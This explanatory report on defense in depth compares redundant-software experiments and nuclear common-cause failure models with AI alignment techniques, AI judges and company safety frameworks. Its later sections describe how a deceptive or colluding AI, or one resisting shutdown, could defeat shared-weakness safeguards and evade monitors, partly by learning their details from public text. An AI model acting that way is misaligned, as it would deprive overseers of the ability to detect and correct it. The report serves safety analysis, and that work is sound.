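They also doubt that strengthening layers against particular risks is necessarily the most important task. Some conditions, such as poor global governance, weaken defenses against many risks without directly threatening extinction. If such a condition raised c, g and e by 20 percent each, the probability of extinction would rise by about 73 percent, because 1.2³ is about 1.73.

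The paper illustrates this kind of weakness with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to the one where the collision happened, and the resulting congestion meant staff could no longer separate taxiing planes from those taking off.

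## An experiment on whether redundant programs fail independently

A weakness shared by several layers of defense can undo much of the benefit of having multiple layers. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Airbus, for example, used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

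Supporters of multi-version programming argued that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input, so each program would need less testing. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Before accepting a program, the researchers ran it on 200 random inputs. They used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that the programs shared.

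They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened about 126 times. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Three or more programs failed together 704 times, while independent failures would have produced fewer than one such case in the million inputs.

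Some of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Similar teaching does not explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined each appeared in programs from both universities.

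Voting still helped a great deal. With a majority vote among three programs, the average failure rate fell from 0.07 percent to about 0.004 percent, a factor of nearly 20. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen by a factor of more than 600. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that people often cite the experiment against N-version programming without mentioning this benefit. They add that the benefit is only an average, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

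### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They said Knight and Leveson had used a casual process with classroom programmers, had tested the programs too little, and had chosen a problem too small to allow much variety. They also said their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

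The UCLA researchers had reported no statistical test of independence. They had counted identical faults and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting their programs. But two programs fail together whenever both are wrong on the same input, even if their faults are different. Many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

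A NASA group led by David Eckhardt tested whether redundant programs fail independently, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected independence, and its members included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

The students had tested their own programs before the researchers ran the 200 acceptance tests, which is evidence against the charge of poor testing. The programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. The latest UCLA experiment had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which probably reduced the variety among its programs.

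The critics may be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared faults, but nobody had compared the two processes in a controlled experiment. Both sides had relied on students writing small programs, so the amount of correlation could be quite different in industry. Knight and Leveson say they concluded only that independence failed for the problem they tested. But their original paper also advised waiting for more evidence before using the method where lives were at stake, so readers had some reason to take it as a broader criticism.

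Testing is unlikely to justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently in the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at the levels of reliability these systems need. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000 trials in a row without a failure. By the same calculation, a rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million trials.

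### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if the programmers have no contact at all. In their model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program gets it wrong. On any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

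P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. E[θ]² is what the probability would be if failures were independent. Since the variance is never negative, the true probability is at least this high, and the two are equal only if every input that occurs is equally hard.

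Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a program that has only five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A single program fails 0.58 percent of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only 0.003 percent of the time. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the probability that the other fails too rises from 0.58 percent to 64 percent.

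So keeping the teams apart prevents them from copying each other's mistakes, but it is not enough to make their programs fail independently, because the teams can still find the same things difficult.

### Using deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the probability that a program written with method A and one written with method B both fail is

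P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to fail where the other succeeds. A negative covariance would make the pair more reliable than if their failures were independent.

Suppose there are two kinds of hard input, each making up 1 percent of the total. Programs written with method A fail on half of the first kind and a tenth of the second, while programs written with method B do the reverse. Neither fails on the other 98 percent of inputs. Every program then fails 0.6 percent of the time. Two method A programs fail together 0.26 percent of the time, and one program from each method only 0.10 percent of the time. Mixing methods is a large improvement, but if the failures were independent, the two programs would fail together only 0.0036 percent of the time.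 Their failures are still positively correlated because both methods fail only on the hard inputs.

If method A failed only on the first kind and method B only on the second, the two programs would never fail together. But it is hard to show that real methods complement each other like this. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in the programs, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived.

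A different method also has to be reliable enough to help. If method B failed on 60 percent of the first kind of input and 90 percent of the second, a mixed pair would fail together 0.39 percent of the time, more often than a pair of method A programs.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and that people have started to experiment with N-version programming again. In Littlewood and Miller's model, programs from the same language model may be closer to programs from one method than to programs from different methods.

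### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Physical machines also have common-cause failures. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Nuclear engineers introduced a simple way to include such failures in a calculation, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables every component in the group, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n parallel components fails with probability q, the probability that they all fail is approximately

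F ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each layer of a defense fails with probability 0.01, and a tenth of its failures have a shared cause.

| Number of layers | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

If three layers failed independently, the probability that all of them fail would be one in a million, but the shared cause raises it to about one in a thousand. A fourth layer reduces that probability by less than 0.1 percent. No number of layers can bring it below βq, so redundancy can improve on a single layer by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 10 here.

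The shared cause behaves like a component in series with the group of layers, because the defense works only if the shared cause is absent and at least one layer works. With three layers, the Birnbaum importance of preventing the shared cause is nearly 1, compared with about 0.00008 for preventing one layer's independent failures, which matter only when both other layers have also failed. Halving β would almost halve the risk, while eliminating one layer's independent failures would barely change it.

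### Measured values

Values of β for hardware are usually between about 1 and 10 percent, so the example is toward the pessimistic end. Analysts of US nuclear plants now mostly use a more detailed model, in which a shared cause can also disable only some of the components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that 1.07 percent of the events in which motor-driven pumps fail to start involve two pumps. Each of these events disables two pumps, so about 2.1 percent of individual pump failures in a group of two are shared, giving a β of 0.021. With that value, three layers like those in the example would all fail about once in 5,000 trials.

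The rate depends on the cause of failure and the type of equipment. Among pump failure events caused by debris, extreme temperatures or other environmental conditions, 3.47 percent involve two pumps, compared with 1.52 percent of those caused by design errors. The rate is several times higher for strainers than for pumps. A single figure for all safeguards would therefore be misleading, and there is little reason to expect figures for pumps to apply to safeguards on AI.

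These measurements also depend on judgment. Two analysts review each event to decide whether it had a shared cause, but analysts can interpret the same report differently (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*).

The number of common-cause events at US plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This suggests that engineers can find and remove shared causes, although a general fall in equipment failures would also have reduced the count. Ma and colleagues note that the fall also makes future estimates harder, because there are fewer events to learn from.

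### Whether another layer helps

The conclusion that a fourth layer is nearly worthless depends on the assumption that a shared cause defeats every layer. We can compare this assumption with Knight and Leveson's results. For example, on an input where four of the 27 programs failed, 6 of the 351 possible pairs failed together. Averaging such fractions over all the inputs gives the rate at which a randomly chosen group of programs all fail.

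| Programs in the group | All fail, per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. But adding the third program still reduced the probability of joint failure by a factor of about 12, and a fourth would reduce it by about the same factor again. If we chose β to match the results for pairs, the beta-factor model would predict almost no benefit from the third program.

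The difference arises because even the hardest inputs made only 8 of the 27 programs fail. Additional layers remain useful when a shared difficulty makes each one more likely to fail, but not certain to. They are nearly useless against a cause that makes them all fail, such as an attacker who can switch off every monitor at once. Before adding a layer, it helps to ask whether it would withstand whatever is most likely to make the existing ones fail.

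### Correlation in series and in parallel

As with Soares's conditions for survival, positive correlation helps a series system and harms a parallel one, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. If three components in series each fail with probability 0.01, the system fails 2.97 percent of the time when failures are independent, and 2.78 percent of the time when a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause shared by all three. If the components are in parallel instead, the same correlation makes system failure about a thousand times more likely.

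Treating all failures as independent overstates how well the layers within a route protect against AI catastrophe, and may slightly overstate the total risk across all routes. When failures are rare, the error about layers usually matters far more.

### When redundancy makes a system less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can make a system more dangerous, both in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites. The calculations so far leave out this possibility, because in them an extra layer may achieve little but never does harm.

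Extra parts add complexity and new ways to fail. In 1966, a piece of metal added for safety at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing a partial meltdown. Similarly, an extra guard at a nuclear site could help thieves. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 1 percent with 10 guards and 10 percent with 100. The guards are in parallel against an outside attack, since any one of them could stop it, but in series against betrayal, since one disloyal guard could be enough for a theft to succeed.

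Separating the teams that write redundant programs can also remove a safeguard. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because the method would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version of the software.

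Sagan's second reason is that people may take less care when they know somebody else is checking. This effect has to be large to cancel the benefit of a second person. If one inspector misses a fault 1 percent of the time, two independent inspectors both miss it 0.01 percent of the time. Each would have to miss ten times as many faults before the pair was no better than one careful inspector. If a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, about 6.5 times as many is enough.

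Finally, people may take more risks because of the extra protection. In the example with β = 0.1, a second layer makes failure about nine times less likely each time something tests the defense. If operators then ran nine times as many equally dangerous operations, the total risk would be about the same as before. They might reasonably accept some of that risk in exchange for more output, but it would be a mistake if they had calculated the protection by assuming independence.

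The main opposition to Sagan came from researchers who study organizations that avoid accidents despite doing dangerous work. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety partly to overlapping checks by different people. Software experiments are also evidence against the general claim that redundancy is harmful. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions of a program were more reliable on average than single versions. However, those experiments measured how the programs failed, and could not show whether the extra protection would lead people to become careless or take more risks.

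The history of nuclear weapons does not settle the disagreement. Sagan found many dangerous incidents, some involving the safety systems themselves, but none led to an accidental nuclear war. His critics can credit the remaining layers for that, while he can reply that luck played a large part.

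## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

Knight and Leveson could run their 27 programs a million times and count the joint failures. Nobody can test alignment techniques for very powerful AI this way, because the systems do not exist yet and a joint failure could be a catastrophe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and the machine learning researcher Florian Mai instead listed seven conditions that could make an alignment technique fail, and judged which of seven well-known techniques would be vulnerable to each.

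Their example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, but all fail together only once in ten billion, assumes that the failures are independent. With perfect correlation, all ten would fail together one time in ten, so nine of the techniques would add nothing. Under the beta-factor model, if even a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten, they would all fail together about one time in a hundred, as often as a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01.

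### The techniques and the failure modes

All seven techniques try to make an AI safe through its training or design, rather than by monitoring it afterward.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more common.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, guided by principles that people wrote.
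- Weak-to-strong generalization: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI, in the hope that the AI will learn to do better than its imperfect supervisor.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them.
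- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, a new AI learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.

A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai consider seven that could affect many techniques:

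- Safety tax: developers will not or cannot accept the extra cost or lost performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: early in its development, an AI starts pretending to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat human oversight.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
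- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalization: an AI behaves well in training but not in new situations.

### Which techniques fail together

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
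| RLAIF | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | Unclear | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Prone* | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | Prone* | Prone* | – | – | Prone |

The asterisks mark three entries where the published table differs from the paper's text. Dung and Mai write that AIs trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table the technique has neither failure mode. They also call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark for that entry. The table above follows the text. The 2025 preprint contains the same mismatches.

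RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. All three adjust an already trained network using human or AI judgments of its output, so poor judgment undermines them all. People cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own ability, and an AI evaluator may be too weak to judge the next generation of AI if progress is sudden. RLHF differs only in that it uses no second AI that could collude with the first. All three are cheap, and RLHF also makes products more useful, so companies have commercial reasons to adopt it.

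Debate and representation engineering largely complement each other. Mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealized conditions, so a debate might expose an AI that only pretends to be aligned. But the two debaters might collude, and if they became capable enough, a human judge could no longer follow the argument. Representation engineering does not rely on a judge or a second AI, though an AI that learns deception early might mislead the researchers who examine it.

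Dung and Mai say Debate and representation engineering together prevent almost all of the failure modes. The exception is dangerous generalization. When they compare the two techniques, they treat it as a problem only for Debate, but their table marks both as prone to it. Debate assumes that an AI trained to be honest stays honest elsewhere, and representation engineering may teach a model to deceive better instead of making it honest.

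Scientist AI and iterated amplification are the techniques that competing developers would find hardest to adopt. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so developers would have strong reasons to use something else. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way. They suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competition, might be better placed to develop them.

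They recommend these two partly because they have the fewest failure modes. After the corrections, iterated amplification has four, while Scientist AI has two, plus one that is unclear. Representation engineering also has two, so by this count it looks at least as good as Scientist AI, and it is cheap.

### Choosing the next technique

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favor a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails along with them. The value of a new layer depends on how often it fails once the existing layers have failed, rather than how often it fails overall. Suppose the existing technique fails 10 percent of the time. One candidate also fails 10 percent of the time overall, but it fails in 80 percent of the cases where the existing technique does, so adding it leaves an 8 percent chance that both fail. Another candidate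 fails 40 percent of the time, independently of the existing technique, so adding it leaves a 4 percent chance that both fail.

We can apply the same reasoning to the table if we assume that each of the seven conditions holds independently with probability 0.3, that a technique fails whenever a condition it is prone to holds, and that the unclear entries cause no failures. These numbers are only illustrative. Representation engineering is prone to two of the conditions, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Adding a second technique changes this probability as follows.

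| Second technique | Fails alone | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Iterated amplification | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Debate | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Scientist AI | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Iterated amplification is more reliable than Debate, but it adds nothing to representation engineering because it fails under both of the conditions that defeat that technique. Debate helps a little because it can still work when an AI is deceptive. Scientist AI helps most because it shares no definite failure mode with representation engineering. The pair still fails about a quarter of the time, because one condition can defeat Scientist AI while another defeats representation engineering.

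Changing a single entry in the table can change the result. The published table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception. If only that entry were changed, the probability that iterated amplification and representation engineering both fail would drop from 0.51 to 0.41. Iterated amplification would then be a better partner for representation engineering than Debate is, instead of a worse one.

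### Limits of a yes-or-no table

An entry of "prone" in the table could mean a 2 percent chance of failure or a 90 percent chance. Suppose a condition holds with probability 0.3 and three techniques are prone to it. If each then fails with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all three fail about 22 percent of the time. If each fails with probability 0.2, all three fail about 0.24 percent of the time. The table would look the same in both cases. As with the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a shared difficulty does much less harm when some of the layers still work despite it.

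The table has no probabilities for the conditions, so counting failure modes gives a remote possibility the same weight as a near certainty. It also omits links between conditions. For example, a sudden jump in capability might make early deception more likely, and a technique vulnerable to one would then fail alongside a technique vulnerable to the other more often than expected from the table.

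The table's entries are the judgments of Dung and Mai, who describe their analysis as highly exploratory. They had much less evidence than analysts of nuclear plants, who have reports of actual breakdowns to work from and still sometimes disagree about whether two failures had a common cause. It would be useful for several researchers to fill in the table separately, with probabilities, and compare their answers.

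Some of the techniques may not work together at all. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering all fit the usual way of building models, in which a model first learns most of its abilities from large amounts of data and then goes through alignment training. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in one process. Scientist AI involves a new kind of training, though a finished Scientist AI might act as a guardrail for another system.

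Even compatible techniques are less separate than a car's front and rear brakes. Training methods applied to one model all change the same network, so a later one could undo the effect of an earlier one. Two methods that each work alone may therefore fail in combination, and the parallel formula does not account for this.

Techniques that developers cannot combine can still be useful as reserves. Dung and Mai give the example of AIs that start resisting shutdown. If this became a serious problem, developers would benefit from having another training method ready that makes resistance less likely. But a reserve helps only if developers notice the problem in time and are willing to switch, so detection and switching are in series with the backup.

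The paper also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other measures that might limit the harm from a misaligned AI. Foom, a magazine that covered the preprint, reported that leading companies' safety techniques do not satisfy the principle of defense in depth. That claim goes further than the paper's analysis. Overlap among training methods is a good reason to add other kinds of safeguards, but it does not show that all of a company's safeguards would fail together.

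### Measured correlations between AI models

Researchers can measure whether different AI models make the same mistakes, which is one part of the problem. Shared mistakes matter for RLAIF, for weak-to-strong training with an AI supervisor, and for any monitoring system where one AI checks another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If it continues, AI overseers will become more accurate but less independent of the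 systems they oversee.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 programs written by AI coding agents instead of students, and again found many joint failures.

Adding more AI judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

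k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation (ρ) was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones.

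Choosing models from different families seems an obvious remedy, but it may help very little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

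As in Littlewood and Miller's formula, the second term is the amount that correlation adds. In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, that change would cut the rate of joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15 percent would cut the joint rate more, to 6.8 percent.

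The measured benefit was even smaller. Mixing families reduced joint errors from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal activity, but raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. The rule of favoring different techniques therefore applies only if they fail differently, and having different developers is weak evidence that they do.

Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written answers reduced joint errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found that the reduction came entirely from the readings being more accurate. The readings' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. This is a reason not to assume that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, provides an independent check. The study did not directly test Debate combined with representation engineering, because it compared the same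 kind of reading in two models.

Safeguards that work in completely different ways can fail almost independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a fixed set of rules and several AI judges that approve or block the actions of AI agents. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Two judges missed 10.5 percent each, and 5.2 percent got past both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent errors.

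The same experiment supports Dung and Mai's rule for choosing techniques. If referring an action to a human does not count as stopping it, the rules missed 13.9 percent of dangerous actions and the judges missed 13.3 percent on average. Yang tested adding either the rules or a fourth judge to teams of three judges. Across the four possible teams, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the team had let through, while a fourth judge caught only 22.

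Being different was not enough. A cruder set of rules that missed 86 percent of dangerous actions caught only 9 more. Cutting the main rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent added nothing to the teams, because the judges already caught every action that the improvement covered. A developer who tested each safeguard separately would have recorded the lower miss rate as progress.

All these studies used ordinary questions or prepared examples, so they measure how often safeguards fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them. Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

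### An intelligent adversary

A reader of Foom's article made a similar objection to Dung and Mai's whole approach. The reader argued that correlations between failure modes do not matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's writer accepted the criticism.

The objection is right about the small numbers that come from multiplying probabilities. Those numbers measure how often the safeguards would all fail together by chance, but a capable adversary would look for a situation in which they all fail instead of waiting for one to arise.

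Correlation still matters. If all the safeguards share a weakness, an adversary has to find only that one. Getting past safeguards with different weaknesses all at once is harder and gives people more chances to notice. Dung and Mai's list includes two failure modes, early deception and collusion, in which the AI itself is the adversary.

One reply to the objection is that a misaligned AI may not know which safeguards exist and could not easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what the AI can do, which makes it less able to defeat the others. This reply has some force, but it depends on keeping the details secret. Companies publish general descriptions of their safeguards, and AI models learn from public text. It also assumes that the alarms work, but an alarm is a safeguard that could fail too.

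The objection applies more to monitoring than to alignment. A monitor matters most when alignment has failed and the AI may be trying to avoid detection. If an alignment technique works, the AI is not an adversary. The exception is an AI that becomes deceptive during training. In the corrected table, five of the seven techniques are vulnerable to early deception, so one such AI might defeat all five.

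### What carries over from industry

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil discusses which ideas from industry apply to AI. The main obstacle to applying them is the lack of data. Engineers usually estimate the chance of an accident from years of records and detailed models of how their equipment works. AI developers instead have test scores, which are a poor guide to what a more capable system will do.

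An alignment researcher who once worked at an engineering company describes a deeper problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Engineers who build equipment that must work the first time know exactly what it should do and in what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its behavior, and they check those predictions against many measurements. None of this is possible yet for an AI that could found and run a company, since nobody can specify in advance what such an AI should do each day. The researcher thinks people will need to understand such an AI equally well before they build it, and that they are nowhere near that point.

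A commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrower tasks first, as car makers do without solving every problem cars cause. The researcher answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Similarly, AI developers can test only in safe conditions, and the conditions that matter most may be very different.

Another commenter hoped that, because a data center would run many copies of an AI, the aligned copies could restrain the rest. How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy is misaligned 0.1 percent of the time and a majority of three copies decides. If the copies fail independently, the majority is misaligned about three times in a million. If they all fail at the same moments, the figure stays at one in a thousand. Copies of one model have the same training, so simultaneous failure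 is a serious possibility.

The distinction between evident and hidden failures carries over better. A driver notices a flat tire at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Hidden failures are dangerous in backup equipment because people rely on protection that is no longer there. The former ExxonMobil engineer worries that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model until it passes their tests for deception, it may become honest or just better at evading the tests. Keeping another alignment technique in reserve would not help if nobody noticed the failure.

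Industry also distinguishes inherent risk, the risk if nobody does anything, from residual risk, which remains after precautions. The engineer takes the inherent risk of extinction from a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording. The engineer then guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would divide this risk by 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would divide it by another 10. That would leave a risk of 0.005 to 0.1 percent. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to quit if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million, or 0.0003 percent.

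Multiplying the two reductions assumes that the ban and the research do not affect each other. A ban might help the research by giving researchers more time. But a government unwilling to enforce a ban might also be unwilling to pay for the research, and then both would fail.

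## Company safety frameworks and the EU code of practice

An AI company now has to judge whether a powerful model's residual risk is acceptable before releasing it. As of late 2026, the rules for that judgment come from a European code of practice and from the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write for themselves.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

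OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's duties under the EU code and a California law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

### The risks and their thresholds

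The code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the AI. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

For most of these risks, OpenAI defines levels of danger by what a model can do. The Preparedness Framework calls the upper two levels High and Critical, and the governance framework calls them tiers 2 and 3. The definitions for weapons and cyberattacks are nearly the same in both frameworks.

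| Risk | High, or tier 2 | Critical, or tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
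| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long tasks and reliably evades many kinds of tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and evades monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | No published definition | No published definition |

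Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI promises to halt development if it has not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, for cyberattacks, and needed stronger safeguards.

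In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It also has a threshold for AI research, which AI crosses when it doubles the rate of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate take one (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels," at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards.

These thresholds describe what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe depends on who uses it and which safeguards work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no number for what is sufficient.

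### Passing every test

The rules for release follow the series structure. Under OpenAI's frameworks, a good result on cyberattacks cannot make up for an unacceptable risk from biological weapons. The EU code likewise lets developers proceed only if they find that every identified risk is acceptable.

Such a rule only helps if the company stops when it fails a test. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in early versions of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, though it says it remains free to pause.

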